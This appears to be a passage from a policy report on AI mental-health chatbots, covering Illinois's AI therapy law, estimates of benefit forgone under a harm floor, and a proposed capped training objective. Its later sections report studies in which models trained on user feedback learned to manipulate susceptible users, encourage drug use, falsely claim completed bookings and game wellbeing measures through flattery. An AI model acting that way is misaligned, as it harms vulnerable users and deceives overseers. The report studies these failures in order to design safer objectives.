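The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on 1 August 2025. Its main provisions are:

- **Therapy by AI.** Nobody may offer or advertise therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it.
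- **Use by therapists.** Professionals may use AI for tasks such as scheduling, billing, keeping records and organising referrals. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect emotions. Any treatment plan it drafts needs their approval.
- **Consent.** If a therapist records or transcribes a session and uses AI to support the work, the client must first agree in writing. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count.
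- **Penalties.** Each violation can cost up to $10,000.
- **Exceptions.** The Act doesn't cover religious counselling, peer support or public self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy.

The Act defines therapy broadly, as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. It has no exception for a chatbot that has done well in a trial. The scripted Tessa might have qualified as self-help material, but its operator would have had to describe the course carefully. A clinic could also struggle to use a chatbot like Limbic, which asks patients about their symptoms.

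The law is less clear about general assistants. An assistant that offers the man with the CV a short course on drinking less might be providing self-help, or it might be trying to improve his behavioural health without a licence. A cautious developer would avoid the question by having the assistant fix his CV and not mention his drinking. The law could therefore discourage proactive help even in conversations that lawmakers never had in mind.

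The Act's stated purpose is to protect patients. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider (2025), its aims also included protecting the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers. The safety concern can still be sincere, but the second aim is a reason to want evidence that patients benefit.

Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont and Nevada alongside Illinois, but these bans differ in what they restrict. The National Law Review's *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders in Regulating the Use of AI* describes the restrictions in Tennessee, Nevada and Vermont as rules on advertising and marketing. Colorado's law resembles Illinois's but lets therapists use AI to collect intake questionnaires. It also exempts supervised research, wellness tools with a disclaimer that they are no substitute for clinical care,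 and technologies that the FDA has authorised. The FDA has not yet authorised any AI device for mental health, so the last exemption has little practical effect on chatbots.

By November 2026, there appeared to be no published evidence on whether the Illinois law had prevented harm, led more people to therapists or left them without help. Because states adopted their laws at different times, researchers could compare therapy visits and crisis calls before and after each one, using other states as controls. They would also need to ask people what they had switched to, because someone who loses a therapy app can still use ChatGPT, which may be less suited to therapy.

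### Untested help and uncounted losses

Some people who have built these tools favour restraint. Joe Braidwood closed his AI therapy app, Yara, after deciding it was too dangerous (Lazzaro, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*, 2025). He argued that AI becomes dangerous, not just inadequate, once someone in crisis turns to it (Behavioral Health Business, *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns*, 2025). Nicholas Jacobson, who worked on the trials of both Tessa and Therabot, wants the field to proceed "with much greater caution" (Geisel School of Medicine, *Regulators Struggle to Keep Up with the Fast-Moving and Complicated Landscape*).

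Their case is strong for eating disorders, which kill an estimated 10,000 or more Americans a year. Ill users may struggle to recognise bad advice, and most people in the UK trial followed GPT-4o's advice even when their problem was severe. On this view, the company should have to show that its product is safe rather than leave vulnerable users to find the faults.

The harm a chatbot does through its mistakes is easier to document than the harm done by withdrawing it. Maxwell had screenshots, and NEDA acted on them within a day. A woman who would have used Tessa that summer, and became ill without it, would have had nothing to post and no reason to think of Tessa.

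A rough calculation suggests how much harm taking Tessa offline could do unnoticed. Tessa reached about 350 people a month. If 10% of them would otherwise have had an eating disorder six months later, and the scripted course halved that, as it might have in the trial, each month offline would mean about 17 more women with an eating disorder. If only one in ten website users engaged with the course enough to benefit, it would mean about two more. Both the 10% and the one in ten are guesses, and some of the 5,289 users were probably testers. But even two more serious illnesses a month would be a large harm to leave out of the decision.

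NEDA was right to switch off Tessa's generative feature, which was untested and had given advice the charity considered harmful. The scripted course is a harder case because it had trial evidence behind it. NEDA could have asked Cass to restore it, but the charity no longer knew what its chatbot contained, and the disputed snack advice may have been part of the script. Thompson said Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all of its content. That condition was reasonable for a pause of a few weeks, but it becomes harder to defend the longer the check takes.

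Organisations in Australia and Canada have offered a scripted chatbot to the public, which Sharp, Marini and colleagues (2026) set out to evaluate in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*. NEDA could have collected similar evidence on the harm from its pause. It could have asked people who used the screening tool still on its website for permission to contact them six months later, then checked how many had found treatment and how many had become ill.

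## How large the forgone benefit is

Nobody has counted the people who went without Tessa, or the users of general assistants who could have had help and didn't. A rough estimate is still possible for one kind of help, coaching for mild to moderate distress. In the middle of the three scenarios below, a million users forgo about 190 SD-years, where one SD-year is a gain of one standard deviation lasting a year. That is about what 1,300 distressed women gained in total from being offered Mindsurf for six months. The low estimate is slightly below zero, and the high one is nearly 15,000 SD-years.

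Most of this range comes from not knowing how many people would accept an offer of coaching from an assistant they had opened for something else. The exact number who could get such an offer is also unknown, but it is certainly large.

### How many people an assistant could reach

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from more than 900 million earlier in the year. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, estimates from OpenAI's own data that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025.

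Little of what these people type is openly personal. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages in the same data. Practical guidance, a broader category that includes tutoring and how-to questions as well as health, accounts for 28.8% of conversations worldwide, according to OpenAI figures quoted in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026). Its share of the Australian conversations was only 14.7%.

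In the surveys behind the UK trial of GPT-4o, up to a fifth of chatbot users regularly asked for personal advice. This can be true even if only 1.9% of messages are personal. A woman who sends 50 messages a week, one of them about her marriage, counts as someone who regularly asks for personal advice, even though 98% of her messages are about something else.

Most surveys come from the United States and Britain, where a minority of ChatGPT's users live. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate paper with a similar title, covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Between 55% and 64% of conversations there were for personal use rather than work or coursework, and health and wellness was a major topic in all four countries. Users outside the richest countries therefore also give assistants plenty of cues.

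In OpenAI's published estimates of severe distress, 0.15% of weekly users express suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania (cited in Ni and Yang). If those rates from 2025 still hold, the two groups now include about 1.8 million and 840,000 people a week, with some overlap. These users need more than a coaching course, so the scenarios below leave them out.

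### Why surveys disagree

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for their mental health differ more than tenfold. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that about a third of respondents had done so in the American survey of 18- to 24-year-olds. Dolan's *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports a share of 2.7% among 24,132 pupils in England. Dolan also cites a review that found published figures ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users and attributed the range to inconsistent definitions.

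Survey estimates differ partly because some count everyone who has ever used a chatbot for support, while others count only regular users. Just 3.6% of the young Americans surveyed did so daily, according to PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health are more likely to* (2026).

The wording of the question matters even more. Harrison Dupré's *A Startling Proportion of Teens Now Prefer Talking to AI* reports a survey of 11- to 18-year-olds in England by the youth charity OnSide. About 39% had used a chatbot for "advice, support or company", but only 11% had turned to one expressly for mental health support. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to make up with a friend belongs in the first group but possibly not the second.

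Use varies widely with age too. In a poll by the health policy organisation KFF (2026), 16% of American adults had used AI for information about their mental health in the past year. The figure was 28% for people under 30 and 8% for those over 50, according to HAP, Pennsylvania's hospital association. Use is also growing. RAND found that 19% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice by November 2025, up from 13% early that year.

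None of this fully explains the English figure of 2.7%. The Youth Endowment Fund surveyed nearly 11,000 teenagers in England and Wales and found that 25% had used AI chatbots for mental health support in the past year. Its participants were 13 to 17, while the 2.7% figure includes 11- and 12-year-olds, but that difference can't explain a ninefold gap.

The pupils in the survey with the lower figure answered at school between February and May 2025, mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool. Chatbots were one option in a list of sources of support that also included clinical services, so a pupil who had vented to ChatGPT after a bad day might not have counted that as support. Nearly 8,000 others stopped before reaching the question, and they may have differed from those who continued.

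All these surveys count people who asked a chatbot for help. The loss under a harm floor falls mostly on people who didn't ask, such as the man with the CV, and no survey has counted them. Without a count, the best available option is to assume that the two groups are about the same size. Distressed people seem to use these tools more than others. Neuroscience News' *Young People Turn to AI for Mental Health Support* reports that 18% of American college students used generative AI for mental health, and that those with moderate to severe depression were about twice as likely to do so.

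### Why results shrink outside trials

Trials tend to overstate what a programme will do once anyone can use it. The participants are volunteers, and researchers remind them to answer surveys and often pay them. Published results overstate it further because journals prefer trials that found an effect.

Suppose a reminder improves behaviour by 0.1 SD, and many teams test it with 50 people in each group. In a trial that small, the measured effect has to be at least about 0.39 SD to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant results, every published trial that favours the reminder will report an effect at least about four times the true one, and trials that correctly find 0.1 SD will go unpublished.

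Research on nudges gives the best measure of this problem. A nudge changes how a choice is presented, for example through a reminder letter or a simpler form, without forbidding anything or changing the price much. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudges in academic journals with those run by two of the largest government nudge units in the United States. They had data from all 126 trials the units had run, covering 23 million people, so nobody had filtered out the disappointing ones.

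| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in take-up | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| Increase relative to the control group | 33.4% | 8.0% |

The nudge units' effect, in percentage points, was about a sixth of the effect in published studies. DellaVigna and Linos attribute roughly 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest came from differences between the nudges themselves. Much of the apparent drop therefore arose because the published studies overstated the true effect.

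A second dispute concerned the average effect of nudges across the whole field. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 400 results and found an average effect of 0.43 SD. They noticed signs of moderate publication bias but presented the average as evidence that nudges work. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected the data for this bias in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, and the average fell to 0.04 SD, with a range from 0 to 0.14.

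Maier and colleagues found the corrected data about equally compatible with no average effect and with a small one, so the title of their reply shouldn't be read as proof that nudges fail. The effects also varied widely, so some nudges probably work well and others not at all. The nudge units' 1.4-point effect needed no such correction, and it suggests that the average is small but real.

Mindsurf's result should shrink less than this because it comes from one large, registered trial and doesn't depend on which of many small studies were published. But this report emphasizes the trial partly because its effect was unusually large and lasting, and choosing it for that reason is a mild form of the same bias.

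### Health apps outside trials

Use of mental health apps falls much faster among ordinary customers than among people in trials. *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) covered 93 popular apps. For the median app, only 3.9% of the people who had installed it opened it on day 15, and 3.3% on day 30. *Is there a trial bias impacting user engagement with unguided e-mental health interventions?* (Baumel, Edan and Kane, 2019) compared the same kinds of programme inside and outside trials. Use was about four times as high in the trials.

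In the Mindsurf trial, by contrast, 36% of women offered the app still used it in week 8. The figures aren't directly comparable, because opening an app at any time in a week is easier than opening it on one particular day. Still, users of a general assistant will probably behave more like the users in Baumel's study than like the women in the Mindsurf trial, who had signed a pledge.

Low use matters less if people learn what they need early, as Mindsurf's users seem to have done. But someone who opens a course once and never returns has probably learned very little. The figures from ordinary apps are therefore a reason to lower the estimates of both how many people count as having taken up coaching and how much they benefit on average.

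### Three scenarios for a million users

Suppose a million adults use a general assistant every week. When one of them shows signs of mild to moderate distress, the assistant could offer a short, structured course and check in for a few weeks, but under a harm floor it doesn't. The table gives three sets of assumptions about what those people miss.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
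| Users the assistant could make the offer to | 3% | 10% | 25% |
| Share of them who take up the course | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Average effect on those who do | 0 | 0.15 SD | 0.33 SD |
| How long the effect lasts | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year |
| Share of the gain they would have got by asking the assistant | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Share cancelled by displaced human help | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Average harm to everyone who gets the offer | 0.05 SD for a week | 0.02 SD for a week | 0.01 SD for a week |
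| **Net forgone benefit** | **−29 SD-years** | **187 SD-years** | **14,802 SD-years** |

The reach figures are based on the surveys. The low figure is close to the English pupils' 2.7% and the high figure to the Youth Endowment Fund's 25%. The middle figure starts from KFF's 16% of adults and allows for people who were only curious or were too ill for coaching.

The uptake estimates are mostly guesses. About 4% of the people who saw Mindsurf's advertisements clicked on them, and the Diabetes Prevention Program attracted an even smaller share of eligible adults. An assistant that responds to something the user has just said should do better than an advertisement, so the middle estimate is 5% and the high estimate is 20%.

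The high scenario sets the effect at the estimated gain for women who downloaded Mindsurf. The low scenario sets it at zero, in line with the UK trial of GPT-4o. The middle scenario uses 0.15 SD, a little under half of Mindsurf's gain, to allow for the waiting list and for less committed users. This is also close to the 0.13 SD that experts predicted for Mindsurf before they saw the results.

Here is the middle scenario in full:

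1,000,000 × 10% = 100,000 people get the offer

100,000 × 5% = 5,000 take up the course

5,000 × 0.15 SD × ½ year = 375 SD-years

375 × (100% − 30% − 10%) = 225 SD-years

100,000 × 0.02 SD × 1/52 year ≈ 38 SD-years of harm

225 − 38 = 187 SD-years

In the high scenario, 250,000 people get the offer and 50,000 accept. They gain 16,500 SD-years, of which 14,850 remain after the two deductions, and the harm of 48 is tiny by comparison. In the low scenario, 300 people take a course that doesn't help them, and the offer slightly bothers 30,000. Requiring assistants only to avoid harm would leave users slightly better off in that scenario.

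The average woman offered Mindsurf gained 0.29 SD over half a year, or 0.145 SD-years, so the middle result of 187 SD-years equals the gain from offering it to about 1,290 women. If the effect on depression scales in the same way, roughly 150 fewer people per million users would have moderate or worse depression for six months. This would be worth having, but most users would notice no difference.

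Multiplying by 1,200 to cover all of ChatGPT's weekly users gives a gain of about 220,000 SD-years in the middle scenario, a loss of 35,000 in the low one and a gain of nearly 18 million in the high one. These totals are even less certain than the figures for one million users because they assume that users worldwide would respond like people in American and British surveys.

### The deductions

A user who is sleeping badly may well ask ChatGPT for advice next week even if it doesn't offer help first. The middle scenario assumes that only 30% of the gain would have come this way, because a single answer helps less than a full course.

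The amount of human help that chatbots displace is harder to judge. Dolan reports that in the English survey, 92.1% of pupils who had used a chatbot for their mental health had also found other support in the past year, and 46.1% had used formal health or social care. This suggests chatbots usually add to human help, but the pupils counted as using both could include some who saw a counsellor in January and then turned to ChatGPT in April instead of going back. In the Mindsurf trial, coaching led more women to therapy, so the deduction for displacement is only 10% in the middle scenario and zero in the high one.

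Both deductions may be somewhat too large. The women on Mindsurf's waiting list were free to talk to their sisters, see a therapist or ask ChatGPT, so the trial's comparison already accounted for some of this help.

The harm in the table is the irritation or embarrassment of getting an unwanted offer. If coaching makes some of the people who accept it worse, their losses would already be part of the average effect measured in a trial. Such losses could still lower the effect in ordinary use. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, says preliminary data suggest that young people with poor mental health seek out chatbots and may then get worse because of them (WUWM's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026)). Her team's study isn't yet published, and surveys can't easily distinguish poor mental health that leads to chatbot use from poor mental health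 that results from it.

### Which input moves the answer most

The next table starts from the middle scenario and changes one row at a time to its low or high value. It treats the two deductions as a single input.

| Input changed | Result with its low-scenario value | Result with its high-scenario value |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake | 7 | 862 |
| Effect | −38 | 457 |
| Reach | 56 | 466 |
| Duration | 74 | 412 |
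| Help already given or displaced | 74 | 299 |
| Harm from the offer | 129 | 206 |

The estimate varies most with uptake, which is how often users accept help they didn't ask for. At 1% uptake the benefit nearly vanishes, and at 20% it is more than four times the middle estimate. This is partly because uptake is so uncertain. Doubling the effect would change the estimate as much as doubling uptake, but uptake has the widest range because nobody has published figures for a general assistant. A developer could measure it within weeks by offering such help to a random sample of users.

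The effect size is the only input in the table that can turn the result negative on its own. With the other inputs at their middle values, coaching has to improve wellbeing by about 0.026 SD among those who accept it, or the irritation of everyone else will outweigh the benefit. If Mindsurf's 0.33 SD effect shrank to a sixth, as the effects of the published nudges did, it would be about 0.05 SD. That is above the minimum, but the net benefit would be only around 41 SD-years.

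Tact matters more than the table suggests, because the assumed harm of 0.02 SD for a week is what one polite offer might cause. If offers were clumsy or frequent enough to lower wellbeing by an average of 0.12 SD for a week, they would cancel the whole benefit in the middle scenario.

### What the estimate leaves out

Coaching for distress is one of several kinds of help that an assistant can withhold under a harm floor. Judging by the txt2stop results, helping people quit smoking might be worth more per person. But the estimate for coaching can't simply be scaled up to include it, because someone who drinks heavily may also be depressed and smoke, and adding three separate estimates would count the same improvement in their life more than once.

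For other kinds of help, no experiment has measured the effect. Examples include an assistant questioning a resignation letter before writing it, or asking a distressed user why he hasn't rung a doctor and then following up. Leaving these out values them at zero, which is probably wrong, but any other number would be a guess.

Effect sizes from questionnaires also leave out some of what people care about. A user might feel better because an assistant checks in every Friday, but gradually stop telling his wife how he is. RAND found that 63% of the young people who asked chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody about it. Some may have had no one to tell, while others may have lost the habit of talking to people, and a mood score wouldn't distinguish the two.

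Autonomy is just as hard to fit into the formula. If two men cut down on drinking by the same amount, one because he thought it over and the other because an assistant wore him down, their gains count equally in the formula. A gain also counts the same whoever gets it, although relief is likely to matter more to someone in moderate distress than to someone who is bored.

### How many people it takes to see a rare harm

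The scenarios leave out very rare but severe harms, such as a suicide attempt that coaching helped to cause. Trials of the usual size would almost certainly miss them. If a harm befalls one user in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one case among n users is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

A trial needs about 30,000 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Mindsurf's trial offered the app to 983 women, which gives a 9% chance.

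Seeing a case also doesn't establish what caused it, because people in distress sometimes attempt suicide without any chatbot. Suppose one person in 10,000 would come to this kind of harm anyway during the study, and coaching raises the figure to two. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% threshold for significance, needs this many people in each group:

7.85 × (0.0001 + 0.0002) ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

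The 7.85 comes from those choices of 80% and 5%. The trial would need about 470,000 people in total, 240 times as many as Mindsurf's trial. If the harm is more common to begin with, the extra cases are harder to spot. With a background rate of one in 1,000, detecting an increase of one in 10,000 would take more than 1.6 million people in each group.

A large developer could reach these numbers. If 6 million ChatGPT users took up coaching, as the middle scenario implies, a harm with a rate of one in 10,000 would affect 600 of them, which is a strong reason to look for it. Detecting harms would be harder than finding enough users, because most severe harms happen after the conversation ends. Researchers would need participants' permission to check hospital and death records for both groups.

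## A bounded objective for user benefit

Coaching might help many users and harm a few, so its developer must decide how hard the assistant should try to benefit users. The simplest approach, training the assistant to raise users' measured wellbeing as far as possible, is dangerous because models trained to please simulated users have learned to manipulate the ones who were easiest to influence. A more cautious approach is a bounded beneficence objective, which rewards benefit only up to a cap, only for goals the user has chosen, and only if the assistant meets the harm floor.

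### A floor without a ceiling

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should aim to do more than prevent harm. Some of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and others at universities. They say safety work sets a "floor without ceiling" because it defines what a model may not do but not what an excellent model would do. A model could satisfy every safety rule and still hurt people slowly, in ways that are hard to measure.

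They compare the field to psychology, which for most of the 20th century concentrated on mental illness and only later studied what makes a life go well. They also point out that doctors promote health as well as treat disease. Their most practical argument is that nobody can list every harm in advance once assistants do complicated work alone. A positive aim might guide a model in situations that no rule covers, though they offer this as a possibility, not a finding.

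Laukkonen and colleagues want AI systems to support human flourishing while remaining safe, and they suggest changes at each stage of development. Developers could include more examples of people helping each other in the training data and train on long-running conversations. An assistant's memory could give more weight to users' long-term projects than to their impulses. Tests could check whether users gain skills or become dependent.

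These suggestions don't amount to an objective that a developer could train on. Laukkonen and colleagues don't say how much benefit is enough, how to weigh it against doing the task well, or who is responsible if the attempt fails. They acknowledge that they don't have a full solution.

They also warn that a system meant to promote flourishing can easily become paternalistic, especially if it hides its values or treats wellbeing as a single quantity to maximise. They distinguish "consented guidance", where a user authorises the system to help them live up to their own goals, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets the goals. Under that distinction, the man with the CV could ask an assistant to help him drink less, but the developer couldn't decide for him that he should.

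### Models trained to please their users

Any measure of wellbeing is a proxy, and training can raise the measure without improving wellbeing, a problem called reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as training that pushes a model toward replies with a high predicted reward but no correspondingly high real value.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how harmful the result can be. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models, who gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They trained the model to earn more approval, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

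In one setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist, about problems such as a temptation to take drugs. In another, they asked it to book travel, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging people to take drugs and falsely telling travellers that it had made their bookings.

At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour. The researchers then reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background details and encouraged only them. It gave nearly everyone else sensible advice, so a developer who looked at average satisfaction would not have noticed the problem.

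Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- **More safety training.** Even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, the model's behaviour in the therapy setting barely improved. It did score better on standard safety tests, which could have given a developer false confidence.
- **Filtering.** A second model removed harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of their trips.

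The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. A developer therefore can't assume that a model is acting in users' interests just because its reasoning mentions them.

These experiments can't show how often real users would reward manipulation, because the researchers designed some of the simulated users to do so. The models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters. But the 2% result means the problem doesn't depend on most users being easy to manipulate.

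### Later evidence from real people

Meta has since trained a model on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that people can attach to a reply from the company's chatbot. Users give hearts to only about one message in 1,000, so the researchers trained a separate model to predict which replies would get one. They added that prediction to the rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the results on live users.

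| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% more | 4% lower | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% more | 16% lower | 2.8% |

The model had learned that people often give a heart to a friendly farewell. At the heaviest weight, it sometimes said goodbye over and over while the user was still typing. This is far milder than encouraging drug use, but it is the same process with real people. The problem was much smaller at the lower weight, which is some evidence for limiting how much reward a model can get from a proxy.

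A heart doesn't show that anyone's life improved, and a better mood after a conversation may not either. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to versions of a model every weekday for four weeks. Some versions were warm and tried to build a relationship, while others were cold and formal.

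People felt about 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale after talking to the warmer versions than after the colder ones. After a month, however, their emotional health was the same, with a margin of error of 0.05 SD, and their social health showed no clear difference. They also reported more sadness, by 6 points out of 100, when conversations with the warmer versions ended.

People rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging in the first conversation, but 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. A developer who trained on ratings from first conversations would have favoured the warmer versions and overestimated how long their appeal would last, without measurably improving users' health.

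### Adding a capped reward for benefit

A bounded objective adds one term to the formula for a harm floor:

maximise expected T + w × min(B, C), subject to expected H ≤ L

T is still how well the assistant does the task, H the harm to the user, and L the most harm the developer will accept. B is the measured benefit to the user, in standard deviations, relative to similar users who got no proactive help. It counts only progress toward goals the user has chosen, so it is zero if there are none. C is the cap, and w is the weight the developer gives to benefit. The term min(B, C) is the smaller of the two, so raising B above C adds nothing to the objective.

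Suppose the man with the CV has told the assistant that he would like to drink less. It could follow one of three policies:

1. Say nothing about drinking and help with the CV.
2. Offer once to check in on Fridays, and drop the subject if he says no.
3. Press him about his drinking every week, whatever he says.

Pressing him could raise his survey score without helping him. He might feel obliged to report progress to an assistant that keeps asking, and fed-up users might stop answering the survey. The table uses invented numbers, with T on a scale from 0 to 1 and w set to 1. It covers the case where the developer's checks find too little harm in any policy to rule it out.

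| Policy | Task (T) | Measured benefit (B) | Real benefit | Total without a cap | Total with a cap of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Offer once | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.99 | **0.99** |
| Press repeatedly | 0.85 | 0.30 | −0.05 | **1.15** | 0.95 |

If the developer rewards only the task, silence scores highest, by 0.90 to 0.89. If it also rewards measured benefit without limit, pressing scores highest by a wide margin, although it leaves the man worse off. If it caps the reward for benefit, a single offer scores highest, because pressing still distracts him from his CV but its extra survey points no longer count.

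The cap doesn't have to be exactly 0.10. If it is higher than that, pressing earns up to w × (C − 0.10) more than a single offer but loses 0.04 on the task. Pressing therefore wins only if

w × (C − 0.10) > 0.04

For an offer to score better than silence, the cap must be above 0.14 when w is 1 and above 0.01 at the other end of w's range. The developer could set the cap near the benefit that honest help produced in a careful trial.

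The cap works here only because weekly reminders lower the task score more than one offer does. If they didn't, the two policies would tie at 0.99 and training could produce either. A small penalty for each uninvited message would break the tie.

### When the measure is wrong below the cap

Now suppose the assistant says nothing useful about drinking but ends the conversation by telling the man how well he is handling it. He enjoys this and gives higher ratings in a survey a minute later. Flattery does not reduce task performance, so its T is 0.90. Its measured benefit is 0.10, the same as for an honest offer, but its real benefit is zero.

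Flattery then totals 1.00 and beats the honest offer's 0.99. Even if the cap is lowered to 0.05, flattery still wins by 0.95 to 0.94. A cap stops the assistant from pursuing ever higher scores, but it can't make the assistant prefer real help to fake help that scores just as well.

Experiments by Williams and colleagues show that models can learn to manipulate people even when the reward is capped. The reward was a thumbs up, and a user can't give more than one for a reply. The models learned to manipulate because some users gave a thumbs up for harmful encouragement and not for honest advice.

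A better measure can fix this problem, but the cap can't. If the survey came three months later and the effect of the compliment had worn off, flattery's B would fall to zero and its total to 0.90, so the honest offer would again have the highest total.

Even if the developer measures B poorly, the cap limits the damage to the assistant's ordinary work. B can add at most w × C to the total score, or 0.10 in this example, so the assistant would lower its total by giving up more than 0.10 of the task score. T has no such cap, so if the developer measures it by asking users whether they liked the reply, the assistant can get a high task score by flattering them. Someone other than the user would need to grade at least some of the work.

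The cap's effect also depends on whether it applies to the average user or to particular groups. Suppose manipulation raises the survey scores of the most easily influenced 2% of users by 1 SD and doesn't change anyone else's. The average rises by 0.02 SD, well below a cap of 0.10 SD, so the model gets full credit for the increase. If the developer caps the 2% separately, their contribution to the average falls to 2% of 0.10 SD, or 0.002 SD, which removes nine-tenths of the reward. To set a separate cap, the developer would have to know who these users were.

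### Letting users choose the goal

In the worked example, the man had already said he wanted to drink less, but in the original conversation he had only mentioned that he was drinking more. If the objective counts only goals he has chosen, an offer to help with his drinking does not count as a benefit unless he accepts it and makes drinking less one of his goals.

But if accepted goals earn rewards, training will favour assistants that talk people into accepting. It will also favour goals that easily raise survey scores. For example, an assistant might steer a man who drinks too much toward keeping a gratitude diary instead of drinking less. The developer could avoid this by writing the offer for the model, keeping its wording fixed, and not rewarding the model when a user accepts.

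An assistant also has to notice the problem before it can offer help. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers people's motivations from what they do on their computers and phones. The paper stresses explicit consent and control over what the system collects, and warns that people may be uncomfortable with how much it can infer about them. Users should be able to accept help with drinking without also agreeing to let an assistant search their old conversations for signs of it.

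### One offer, no deception

Developers could enforce a limit of one offer through ordinary software rather than through training. The software would record that the assistant had raised alcohol and block it from doing so again unless the man brought it up. This would prevent most pestering even if the cap were too high or the survey wrong.

One drawback of the rule is that someone who says no in March might be glad of the same offer in September, so the developer might let the refusal expire after six months or a year. The rule would also need an exception for imminent danger, which OpenAI already requires its models to address.

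A ban on deception should be a fixed limit, not another term in the objective. If lying only lowered the score, a model could make up for it with enough measured benefit. In the reasoning that Williams and colleagues recorded, their model was often willing to deceive users, supposedly for the users' own good, which suggests how that might look.

Banning false statements isn't enough. When filtering stopped the model in the booking experiment from lying, the model discouraged people from travelling, which doesn't require saying anything untrue. An assistant could similarly influence the man's drinking without lying, by mentioning only alcohol's worst effects. The ban should therefore also cover leaving out facts that would change his decision and hiding why the assistant raised the subject.

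*CogManip* (2026) looks for such behaviour by testing for 15 manipulation strategies in 1,000 simulated scenarios. But a language model plays the user, and *CogManip*'s designers acknowledge that real people may react and resist differently.

### A group that gets no offers

To estimate B, the developer needs to know how users would have done without proactive help. It could randomly choose a small share of the users who have agreed to this and give them an assistant that answers any question but doesn't offer help or send reminders.

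The comparison also shows why the developer should apply the cap to the estimated difference between groups, not to one person's survey answers. Moods vary by far more than 0.10 SD for reasons unrelated to an assistant. For example, a person's score may rise by half a standard deviation because they got a job. The benefit can therefore only be estimated by comparing groups.

If many more people get offers than don't, the number needed in the comparison group for an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.10 SD is roughly

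7.85 ÷ 0.10² = 785

Checking the most easily influenced 2% separately would take 785 of them, which would require a comparison group of about 39,000 people. More would be needed if some didn't answer the survey. A large developer could manage this, but a small one probably couldn't.

The comparison group would get what nearly everyone gets now under a harm floor. Some people will object to withholding help from this group, but the developer doesn't yet know that the help is good for its members. If the benefit became clear, the developer could shrink the group.

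A random comparison doesn't correct for dishonest or missing answers. If people who get weekly messages exaggerate their progress and people who don't get them answer accurately, the measured difference between the groups will be too large.

### What the tests and surveys miss

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a set of tests meant to show developers, before they release an assistant, whether it helps people. The set has 460 measures of good behaviour, such as recommending professional mental health support, and 349 of bad behaviour, such as making value judgments on the user's behalf. For each measure, a language model plays a teenager or an adult in several conversations with the assistant, and another model judges whether the behaviour occurred.

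The first release covers ten models and 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of tests but avoided the undesired behaviour in only 53.1%. They were weakest at supporting users' own learning. In emotional conversations, they avoided encouraging people to keep talking in only 1.7% of tests, which suggests that they may not make one offer and then stop.

These figures don't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the simulated users deliberately put pressure on the models. The majority view of outside experts matched the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, but agreement among the experts varied widely from measure to measure.

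MIT Media Lab says that ImpactBench scores don't directly measure effects on users. An assistant can pass a test by recommending a therapist, whether or not a real user would contact one. An assistant trained on ImpactBench's measures might recommend therapists to people who don't need one.

The makers of HumaneBench, another benchmark for how chatbots treat people, contributed to ImpactBench. A benchmark like this can help a developer reject a model that flatters users or encourages dependence, but it can't provide a value for B in the formula because it doesn't track how real people are doing.

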